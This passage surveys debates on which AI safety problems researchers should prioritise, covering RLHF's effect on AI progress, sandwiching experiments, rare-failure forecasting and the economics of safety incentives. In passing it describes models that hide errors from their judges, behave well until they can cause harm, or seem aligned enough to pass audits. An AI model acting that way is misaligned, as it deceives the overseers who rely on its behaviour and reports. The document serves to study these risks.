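Another commenter returned to Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, arguing that if he didn't work on the company's model spec, which describes how its AI should behave, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. The commenter also argued that researchers make the most progress on a serious problem when it is legible, because they can then produce it in experiments. Dai's comparison of the two kinds of problem assumed they were equally tractable, and this objection suggests that they seldom are.

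### Legible to whom

Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree and says he treats it as yes-or-no to keep the explanation simple, but the simplification affects his advice. If leaders partly understand a problem, trying to solve it may be one of the better ways to explain it to them, since a failed fix shows them something an essay can't. A researcher who followed the simple version might leave such a problem just when more work would have made it fully legible.

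Legibility also depends on the audience. One commenter thought Dai and researchers who study current models might disagree less about the principle than about which problems leaders can see. Many of those researchers would say they already work on illegible problems, because company executives still don't grasp ordinary alignment problems. They may also expect leaders to notice more as AI improves, and so think it useful to have solutions ready. Shlegeris said that choosing projects requires this kind of forecast. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems.

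Dai has a similar complaint about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns the public about AI takeover. He thinks it relies too much on a single danger. If somebody solved alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold back, even though many other problems would remain.

### Fixes that hide other faults

John Wentworth agreed with much of this but said he didn't worry much about false confidence using up time. He worried that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. His main example was RLHF, which he thinks trains a model to produce whatever errors its judges overlook.

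This version of the argument doesn't need the halt assumption, because training that hides errors does damage whether or not leaders are waiting for it. But the damage comes more from the method than from the choice of problem. Someone persuaded by Wentworth could still work on hallucination, for example by making a model cite sources that readers can check.

Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's own version of the argument because it has the form "if we do something good, people will respond by doing something bad, so we shouldn't do it". He said the standard reply is "good things are good", though he didn't necessarily endorse it. Dai answered that the argument against advancing AI capabilities has the same form. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds a dangerous thing. Dai pointed out that a more capable AI also does harm through other people, who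 deploy it too early or fail to secure it, and that people who favour capabilities research could also say "good things are good".

Safety work and capabilities work can differ in how much good they do directly and how much they speed up deployment, and researchers have to estimate both. Dai is right that the number of other people involved doesn't separate the two.

### Screening out work that advances capabilities

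Some researchers use a narrower test and look for capabilities externalities, the improvements in a model's general abilities that come as a side effect of safety research. In the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside (2022) go through a list of research areas and ask how far progress in each would advance general capabilities. They think any area that many researchers take up should advance those capabilities very little.

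Some parts of a topic can pass the test while others fail. Hendrycks and Woodside split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (stating how confident one should be) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). Making a model more accurate makes it more capable in general, so accuracy fails the test. Honesty mostly passes, although they warn that detecting a model's lies could uncover hidden knowledge that someone could use to make it more capable. Someone working on hallucination could therefore study why a model asserts things it internally represents as false, and leave its gaps in knowledge to industry.

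Training a model on which summaries or films people prefer does badly on the test, because "humans prefer smarter models". Hendrycks and Woodside would rather have models learn lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality. Their clearest example of work that passes is making models avoid gaining more power than they need. This would tend to make the models less capable and could make them less profitable, and Hendrycks and Woodside question whether any military would want it. In cases like this, the test favors the same work as the advice to choose problems the market doesn't reward.

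The Hendrycks and Woodside test and Dai's argument can lead to different conclusions, however. Honesty research might add nothing to a model's general abilities and still reassure a hospital or a government enough to deploy it. Such research would pass the test, but the deployment would count against it on Dai's reasoning. A strict screen can also reject a project that would help safety a great deal and capabilities a little, and keep one that would do little for either. Comparing such projects requires estimating how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of the research, which people have attempted for RLHF.

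### What RLHF changed

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to train it on people's judgements, perhaps made with help from AI. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in these deeper difficulties. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start working on its flaws.

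OpenAI published the first RLHF results in 2017 and finished its first project using the method on language models in 2019. After a follow-up paper, the method seemed ready for products, and some of the team began applying it to them. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF. Critics of the work say safety researchers solved a legible problem, models that ignored instructions or said offensive things, and started a commercial race.

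Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks the effect was small because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well, and because people at OpenAI who wanted to make useful products would have turned to RLHF or something equally good. He adds that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

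Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion below the post. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he estimated was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Outside OpenAI, only Anthropic had set up an RLHF pipeline, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easily accessible chat assistant and because people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

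The two came closer once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. He worried even more about the number of companies drawn into the race and the difficulty of regulating them.

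A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for aggressive replies. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could decide whether a product was viable. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. One commenter suggested that RLHF improved good answers only modestly but did considerably more to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano's comparisons of average quality would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company worried about its reputation decides whether to release a chatbot largely by its worst answers.

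In the earlier example, researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving an illegible problem. Losing 16 weeks out of ten years lowers their chance of solving it by about one percentage point, while losing four days lowers it by about 0.03 points. The dispute over RLHF is therefore partly about which of these losses its benefits had to outweigh.

### Harder problems that depend on easier ones

Christiano thinks the main benefit of work on RLHF is that research on harder problems builds on it. Debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, both need a model that can learn from an expensive human judge. He thinks researchers learn more about how such training will eventually fail by building it and watching than by arguing. Building it also helps them produce realistic failures, such as a model that misleads a weak overseer. It is also hard to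 interest people in the flaws of a method that nobody has implemented.

He also rejects the idea that leaving models with obvious faults would have forced companies to look for deeper solutions. He argues that companies would have used other hacks and adopted RLHF later, that people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt. He thinks the early delay is worth much less than it appears, because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous.

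One critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, the researchers are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is most of what anyone achieves in science. Both of his claims can be true if the work brought RLHF forward by much more than it brought AGI forward. If a method arrives a year early and AGI arrives a few days early, researchers have nearly a year more to study the method's flaws before AGI.

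But an early start helps only if researchers can use it, and Christiano concedes that follow-up work to RLHF went worse than he had planned. Most of it didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of the RLHF work, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that suited small models.

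Dai accepts that solving a hidden problem can require solving a visible one first. He questions how promising methods built on RLHF are, and asks whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. For many of the philosophical problems on his list, nobody has shown that better-behaved chatbots are a necessary step.

Christiano defends only some projects that improve RLHF, and he asks for an argument that the research addresses an important failure. He favours work on rare, high-stakes errors that developers can't train against directly, questions where human judges can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and models that seem to have information they don't report to users. A company could improve its chatbot's ratings for years without making progress on any of these.

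## The case for working on these problems anyway

In 2021, Christiano answered Critch in an online discussion of Critch's stories about automated companies that run the economy and slowly use up things people need, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch thought additional researchers should study how AI-run companies and countries could bargain with and govern one another. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their AI systems do what the companies wanted, which he didn't expect. Christiano took him to mean that the companies would be trying so hard that a few more alignment researchers would hardly change the outcome. Christiano disagreed for four reasons: few people were working on the problem yet, early work has leverage, AI may progress too fast for solutions developed late to be ready in time, and customers may accept systems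 that only appear aligned.

### Starting before industry does

Christiano argued that because few people were working on alignment, even a handful of newcomers would be a large proportional increase. On its own, this isn't a strong reason to work on these problems. As an invented example, suppose 50 people work on a problem for three years and industry then puts 5,000 people on it for five. One extra person during the first three years adds 2% to the effort in that period but only about 0.01% to the total of roughly 25,000 person-years. If the later workers would have repeated the early work anyway, the newcomer has achieved very little.

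Christiano's claim of neglect has also held up better for some problems than for others. Delaney and colleagues counted many company papers on human feedback up to mid-2024, which makes that problem hard to call neglected. They found none on controlling an untrusted model, where the claim was still persuasive.

His claim about leverage is a better answer to Critch, because it explains how early work could matter even if many industry researchers arrive later. He thought it was very difficult to expand a research field quickly. Suppose newcomers need experienced people to train them, so the field can at most double each year. At that rate, a field of 50 people takes about 6.6 years to reach 5,000, and a field of 60 takes about 6.4. Ten extra people at the start therefore let the field reach 5,000 about three months sooner, which adds some 1,300 person-years of work.

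This argument depends on experienced people being the bottleneck. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, guessed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that a strong software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months to contribute to some alignment projects. If so, companies can add engineers fairly quickly when they want to. Cotra also thought the projects would need lead researchers with good judgement, who may take longer to train. AI agents need no such training, though the agents Chen and colleagues used still relied on earlier human research.

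Fast AI progress makes a head start more valuable. In the same example, if dangerous systems arrive after three years, a field that started with 50 people has 400, and one that started with 60 has 480. If they arrive after ten years, both fields reached 5,000 long before, and the difference is small. If they arrive very soon, however, a head start helps less because the newcomers are still learning.

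Christiano worried that alignment problems would be especially hard to solve just in time if people had no idea beforehand what they were doing. This has become less of a concern for faults that people can already measure, because AI agents can now find partial fixes for them quickly. The worry still applies to faults that nobody has a good test for yet.

### Customers who are satisfied too easily

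Christiano's last reason was that, for many uses, people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, kept the board happy and passed the best audits humans could follow. Thousands of good engineers wouldn't solve this problem if their employer asked them only to satisfy customers.

In one of Critch's stories, a company's board holds regular meetings with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board holds fewer of them, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings. To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a standard case of misalignment. Critch thought such a system might be only slightly misaligned, and that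 the companies needed an agreement to keep holding the meetings.

They disagreed about the remedy, but both expected the market to accept an unsafe system. Critch said in the same discussion that companies decide whether to deploy a system mainly by whether its reliability passes some threshold. He expected the threshold to be whatever serves each system's owners, which could be well short of what human survival requires.

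Christiano offered no evidence about how often customers would be fooled, and in some cases they plainly wouldn't be. He himself asked Critch why shareholders would put up with companies that stopped benefiting them. People tend to notice errors that soon cost them money. His argument is more convincing for harm that builds up slowly, falls on somebody other than the customer, or is hard to trace to the AI system.

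### Where the next researcher should go

Critch replied that he wasn't asking Christiano to leave alignment. He said technology companies still needed people to work on it, and he didn't want to convert existing alignment researchers unless they were naturally interested in something else. But if "another Paul" who cared about extinction came along, Critch thought they would do more good by studying problems that involve many people and many AI systems, because those problems will greatly affect what companies and governments *want* their systems to do. He gave the same advice to anyone who would otherwise go into capabilities research.

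Christiano thought the next person should consider alignment too. He argued that most of the disasters Critch describes would not happen if each system really served its owner, and that companies would have less reason to sacrifice alignment if it put them at less of a competitive disadvantage. Critch put the chance that competition between two or more cultures causes human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single takeover of the world at about 3%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which danger is larger, and a forecast of company spending can't settle that.

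Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on both sides, agreed with Critch that companies have strong incentives. Partly for that reason, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 10% if nobody motivated by the long-term future intervened. He still guessed that an additional technical researcher would do more good in alignment, which is consistent because a 10% risk of existential catastrophe leaves a great deal to work on. But he thought that for any one person, the choice between the two topics mattered less than which one they found more interesting.

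### Work that a company would have little reason to do

Cotra proposed research on current commercial models that was meant not to duplicate what companies do. She calls a model narrowly superhuman if it is better than some group of people at a particular task, or could be with the right training. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had learned so much about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people who knew less about illness than the model could get the best advice out of it and tell whether they had succeeded. She saw this as a small version of the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than any person.

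The project she recommends most specifically is "sandwiching":

1. Researchers choose a task at which the model falls between two groups of people. If the task is writing short programs, the groups could be people who can't code and professional engineers.
2. The engineers train one copy of the model with their own examples and judgements, which shows how good the model can become.
3. The people who can't code train another copy without the engineers' help. They can use AI assistants, divide a question among several people, or have the model explain its answers in simpler terms.
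4. The researchers compare the two copies. If the second is about as good, people have successfully supervised a model that knows more than they do.

Cotra expected readers to find her proposal suspiciously close to profit-seeking, since it aims to make models useful. She answered that researchers would keep a model the same size, while a company can often improve results most cheaply by making the model bigger. Researchers would also choose tasks because they are difficult, while a company would prefer tasks where copying human examples is enough to make money. Researchers would look for methods that work in many subjects and on models 100 times larger. A company building a self-driving car doesn't need such general methods and can rely on hand-written driving rules.

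Sandwiching is the clearest example of the difference, because it rules out the obvious commercial solution of paying the engineers. But the difference may not last. Once a model is better than every available expert, a company can't hire better judges either, so it has its own reason to learn how weaker judges can train a stronger model. Anthropic was already using AI agents to work on a version of that problem in 2026, but it also employs people who worry about long-term risk, so its interest isn't good evidence of what customer demand alone would have produced.

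In 2021, Cotra estimated that all work on training models from human examples and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. She thought only a small part of the larger sum went to projects like hers. She also cited a 2020 OpenAI project that trained a model to summarise Reddit posts from human feedback. Christiano led it because he was concerned about long-term risk, and she thought it reasonably likely that nobody would otherwise have published anything of similar scale and quality for another year or so. She was therefore claiming a modest head start, and the dispute over RLHF was about whether such a head start is worthwhile.

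Cotra thinks that for most people the value of joining a field first rises and then falls as the field grows, whereas the standard view is that each newcomer adds less than the one before. An almost empty field has nobody to train newcomers, nobody for experienced researchers to hire, and no audience for results. She guessed that the value of joining experimental alignment work was still rising in 2021. Company research has grown since then, so her guess may no longer hold for the popular topics.

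Cotra was somewhat less enthusiastic about one kind of commercially useful work, making models more reliable, and her reason resembles Critch's. A company can avoid tasks that are hard to supervise by selling products in areas where experts can check the answers, but those products still have to be fairly reliable. She also thought most reliability work didn't involve tasks that people find hard to judge. Someone who follows her advice would leave much of the work on hallucination to industry and study false answers that the people training the model can't recognise.

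She admitted that her projects weren't designed to deal with a model that behaves well in training and turns on people later. She expected milder versions of that behaviour to appear first, which researchers could then study. To people who feared that useful demonstrations would speed up AI, she replied that spending on AI was about 100 times larger than spending on this sort of alignment work. Each dollar spent on the alignment work would have to attract $100 of other investment to have a proportionally large effect. She thought that unlikely but conceded that exciting demonstrations attract investors more than written arguments do.

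### What sells and what safety requires

Companies may also stop too early on the problems they do take up. Once customers will pay for a product, improving it further competes with building new features for the same staff. Shlegeris similarly expected developers to adopt simple versions of techniques without necessarily pushing them to their limits.

Critch's requirement that each of a million operations be about 99.99994% safe shows how large the gap could be. It comes from asking for a 55% chance that none of them leads to a disaster. If p is the chance that one operation is safe, then

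p^1,000,000 = 0.55

ln p = ln 0.55 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ −0.0000006

p ≈ 0.9999994

A product that works 99.9% of the time might sell well, but it would fail about 1,000 times in a million operations. That failure rate is roughly 1,700 times too high for Critch's purpose.

Multiplying p by itself assumes that failures are independent, meaning that whether one operation fails has no bearing on whether another does. Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, because they have the same weaknesses. The average number of failures doesn't depend on this assumption, but the chance of having none at all depends on it heavily. Here is a system that is 99.9% reliable over a million operations, under different assumptions:

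| How failures occur | Average number of failures | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation fails or succeeds independently | 1,000 | practically zero |
| Operations come in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and each batch fails or succeeds as a whole | 1,000 | 37% |
| A single flaw, if the system has it, makes every operation fail | 1,000 | 99.9% |

When failures cluster, disasters are rarer but larger. A company that measures only average reliability can't tell whether its system's failures are clustered or independent. Critch's figure still holds without independence if 99.99994% means the chance that each operation is safe given that all the earlier ones were.

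Independence matters for safeguards as well. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 operations, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. In a million operations, the model gives about 1,000 harmful answers. About one gets through if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but all 1,000 could if the filter fails on the same inputs as the model. An attacker will deliberately look for inputs that defeat both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) asks whether several influential safety techniques, including RLHF, fail independently or in the same ways.

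### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal failures at these rates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions a day. They measure the chance that a particular query produces a particular bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

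1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few queries often account for most of the risk. Imagine 10,000 queries, of which one has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous answer and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance. The model answers safely 99.995% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one dangerous answer is just over 50%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the one query. A test on 100 queries chosen at random would miss that query 99% of the time.

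Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. To test this on misuse, they had a model write requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will later receive. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies as determined attackers would, so the true risk from determined attackers could be higher.

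### When the remaining failures matter

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. For example, if a model drafts a million advertisements and 1,000 are bad, that may be tolerable, because users throw the bad drafts away and the company trains the model to do better.

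Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall compared with a fully aligned one should grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. If T rises from 10,000 to a million, √T rises only from 100 to 1,000, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. This is reassuring only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could help somebody start a pandemic, ρ is enormous and retraining comes too late. The argument is also heuristic for neural networks, since the mathematical guarantee covers simpler kinds of learning.

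Some cases fall in between. If a system that recommends drug doses makes 1,000 dangerous errors and nobody checks them, it could injure 1,000 patients. The hospital can still withdraw it, so this is less serious than an irreversible disaster, but the patients' injuries are permanent and customers may not have demanded anything better. For harm that accumulates, such as pollution, the average matters more than the worst case. Critch imagines limiting a million operations to 100 units of damage, which allows 0.0001 units each. (He gives 0.00001, apparently a slip.)

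Small stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI could still do great harm there if people can't understand what it is doing, because the situation could get worse in many tiny steps. Retraining corrects only the errors that somebody recognises. People can therefore live with the remaining failures only if each one is small, somebody notices it, and the developer corrects it before the damage adds up.

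### Research that makes regulation feasible

Governments can require a higher standard than customers do, and, as Critch argued, research can make this easier by showing that the standard is technically possible. When a company meets a social or political demand, it shows that its competitors could too, which may mean contradicting firms that say it can't be done. Critch calls this legitimizing the demand. He thinks research on fairness and interpretability already does this, and that research on group decision-making prepares for future demands.

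He doesn't apply the argument to robustness, but it seems to fit. Suppose a regulator wants medical chatbots to give dangerous advice no more than once in a million answers. If the best known system does so once in 1,000, every manufacturer can say that nobody could comply. A research group that achieves one in a million removes that excuse, even if its system is too slow and expensive to sell. By this argument, a fault that companies are already working on can still be worth researching, as long as the research aims at a standard the market doesn't demand.

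The regulator would also need a way to check compliance. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could reduce the number of trials needed, though a regulator might hesitate to rely on an estimate that can be wrong by a factor of ten.

A weak rule can also be a useful beginning. Critch values the European Union's data protection law, GDPR, despite its flaws, because lawmakers can now amend it without first arguing about whether to regulate data at all. But a feasible fix doesn't create the political will to require it. Critch claims only that having one would make it "a bit harder" for companies to call the demand impossible, and he warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are. By Dai's reasoning, the same fix might also reassure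 leaders, who would then deploy the system in more dangerous settings before any law raised the standard.

### Leaving the commercial part and taking the rest

Someone who accepts the argument from partial solutions can still follow the advice to avoid commercially rewarded problems. If industry reduces hallucination only enough to sell chatbots, the hallucination that remains is the neglected problem, and a researcher can work on that and leave the rest to industry.

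Whether researchers should skip a problem that companies will work on anyway depends on the harm its failures do. Suppose a company cuts a model's failure rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 and then stops. Over a million operations, failures fall from 10,000 to 1,000. If every failure does the same small harm, the company has prevented 90% of the harm, and an outside team that halves the remaining failures prevents another 5%.

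If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the company's improvement has made practically no difference, and the outside team's wouldn't either, because 500 failures are as disastrous as 1,000. If failures are independent, progress starts to matter only when the expected number is close to one. Researchers can get it that low with much better methods, or by reducing the number of operations that could cause a catastrophe. With only 1,000 such operations, a 99.9% reliable system has one expected failure and about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and halving its failure rate raises that chance to about 61%.

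This favours some projects on commercial faults over others. Companies will pay to make a chatbot slightly more accurate on common questions. Finding the rare query that produces a lethal answer, or learning to train a model on questions its judges can't answer, is less likely to earn money soon. Companies still do some of this work, though. Most of the researchers who worked with Jones on forecasting rare behaviours were at Anthropic, so a newcomer should also check whether each part of the remainder is neglected.

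Problems that companies won't solve may also be hard to work on without working on those they will. Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that harder methods build on it. Some projects also need access to a company's models. When Cotra made her proposal, only a few organisations offered jobs doing such work, and most of it could be done only inside companies. She suggested that academics could use open models such as Google's T5, but she wanted researchers to start with the largest model they could get, because a small model is less likely to have knowledge its supervisors lack.

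## Which safety properties customers, reputation and law reward

A company's incentive to fix a fault depends on what the fault costs the company, which may be far less than what it costs everybody. Economists have studied this gap in other industries, and their work suggests that a market rewards a safety property when

- buyers can observe it, either before they pay or soon enough afterwards to change supplier;
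- the harm it prevents would fall on the buyer or the seller and not on other people;
- providing it doesn't make the product less useful;
- the harm would come soon, while the company can still lose sales over it.

A property can meet each condition partly, and the shortfalls multiply. Let H be the harm that a fix would prevent, b the share of it that would fall on customers, and n the share of the customers' harm that they would notice and blame on the product. Let d be a discount for delay, since money lost in five years matters less to a company than money lost now. If customers will pay to avoid the harm they notice, the fix is profitable when

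H × b × n × d > cost of the fix + sales lost because the product is less useful

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault does $100 million of harm and costs $20 million to fix.

| Who bears the harm, and when | Company's gain from the fix | Company's cost | Is the fix profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear all of it, notice all of it, and suffer it at once | $100m | $20m | Yes |
| Customers bear half and notice all of their half | $50m | $20m | Yes |
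| Customers bear half and notice half of that | $25m | $20m | Barely |
| Customers bear half and notice half of that, five years later (discounted at 10% a year) | about $16m | $20m | No |
| Customers bear half and notice half of that at once, but the fix loses $10m of sales | $25m | $30m | No |

The fix does more good than it costs in every row, but a company that cares only about profit would make it in just three. The formula tends to overstate the company's incentive to make the fix, because it assumes the company can charge customers the full value of the harm they avoid.

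### Faults that buyers can't see

Economists classify goods by when buyers learn their quality. People can inspect clothes before buying them, and they find out what a wine is like by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the credence good, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. Repairs are the usual example. A driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers still worry about this after paying the bill. Some economists also use the term for tuna caught without harming dolphins, because shoppers know what they want but can't check that they got it.

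Many safety properties of AI systems resemble credence goods. A hospital can tell whether a chatbot is slow or rude, but it can't easily tell whether the chatbot overlooks one rare illness or whether the developer ever tested for that.

When buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive good ones out of a market. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to explain why security products are bad. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will pay $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only the bad ones remain on sale, and the price falls to $1,000. A developer that pays for safety its customers can't see has the same problem as the owner of a good car, who can't charge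 more for better quality.

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested what keeps sellers honest in such markets. They had 936 people take part in a laboratory market as buyers or sellers. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and didn't know which. The seller found out, chose a treatment and charged for it. A buyer who needed the expensive treatment and got the cheap one received nothing of value. The researchers switched four rules on and off in every combination, which made 16 different markets:

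- Liability: the seller has to provide a treatment that works.
- Verifiability: the seller has to charge for the treatment actually provided.
- Reputation: buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before.
- Competition: buyers can choose among several sellers.

Standard theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, while verifiability had at most a minor effect. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often gave the cheap treatment to people who needed the expensive one. By contrast, in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase, both reputation and competition improved what sellers provided.

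Buyers in the credence-goods experiment knew only how sellers had treated them personally. Customers of AI companies can also learn from journalists, security researchers and one another, so reputation probably works better for AI than in the laboratory. This gives safety researchers a reason to test commercial products for hidden faults, even if they leave the fixing to the companies, because publishing the results can cost a company sales over faults that customers couldn't see themselves.

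### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers, but drivers want good brakes for their own safety, so the market gives pedestrians some protection. It gives much less to people accused of crimes when courts buy biased software to predict reoffending, because the courts don't suffer from the bias.

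Anderson's evidence from cash machines suggests that it can matter a lot who pays for fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The banks offered much the same service, so liability is a plausible explanation for the difference, though a comparison of four countries can't rule out others.

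Anderson also discusses attacks in which criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. The economist Hal Varian had pointed out that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. Customers will probably feel the same about AI agents. They have good reason to demand an agent that nobody can turn against them, but less reason to care if it can be turned against a stranger.

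Companies have especially weak incentives to prevent catastrophes. Askell and colleagues note that a company can't pay for more damage than it can afford, so it may give too little weight to very large losses. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million, one two-hundredth as much. Executives would also suffer in a disaster that affected everybody, so they have a reason to be careful that this calculation leaves out.

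Strong incentives don't guarantee success either. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which would take 100 million hours.) He thinks defenders can overcome this disadvantage if one fix removes many bugs at once, or if the part of the system that must be secure is small enough to check completely.

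### Competition and speed

Anderson also explains why software companies once sold insecure products even though customers complained. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching is expensive, so the first company to attract many users may keep them. He therefore considers the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets. Strict security would also have made work harder for the outside developers whose applications attracted customers. The pressure to ship early may be weaker in AI, because a chatbot doesn't obviously become more useful to one person when others use it. But businesses that build products on a particular model face some cost in switching.

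Askell and colleagues argue that competition between AI companies can lead to less safety. A company certain of being first to market would invest in safety to the extent that customers, courts and regulators rewarded it. In a race, a company can gain time by cutting safety work, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Each company may end up no further ahead of its rivals but with a riskier product. A price war also hurts the companies, but unlike this race, it benefits their customers.

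Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may be false. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. Pharmaceutical companies also race to be first, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive enough to prevent a similar decline in safety. They expect AI companies to cooperate more readily on safety if they trust each other and if a company loses little by being careful when others aren't.

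Competition can push companies to fix faults that customers can compare between products, but it can also discourage them from spending time on faults that customers can't see. The pressure to neglect a fault is greater when fixing it makes the product worse. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that such trade-offs may lead one or more developers to take a riskier approach, even if most prefer a low-risk one.

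### What three companies published

If these conditions matter, they should affect which safety research companies do. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated up to July 2024, and sorted each into the one area that fit it best. Some papers came from the companies' own websites. Others came from a preprint server, where they searched titles for safety terms and kept papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies.

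To allow for unpublished work, they also considered how much each area of research would help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

| Area | Papers | Share | Main incentive or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | May help companies design better models and explain decisions to regulators |
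| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Prevents embarrassing failures and opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Regulators increasingly ask for them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Restrictions may make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Makes products more dependable |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% | Pays off late, and the systems may be less capable |
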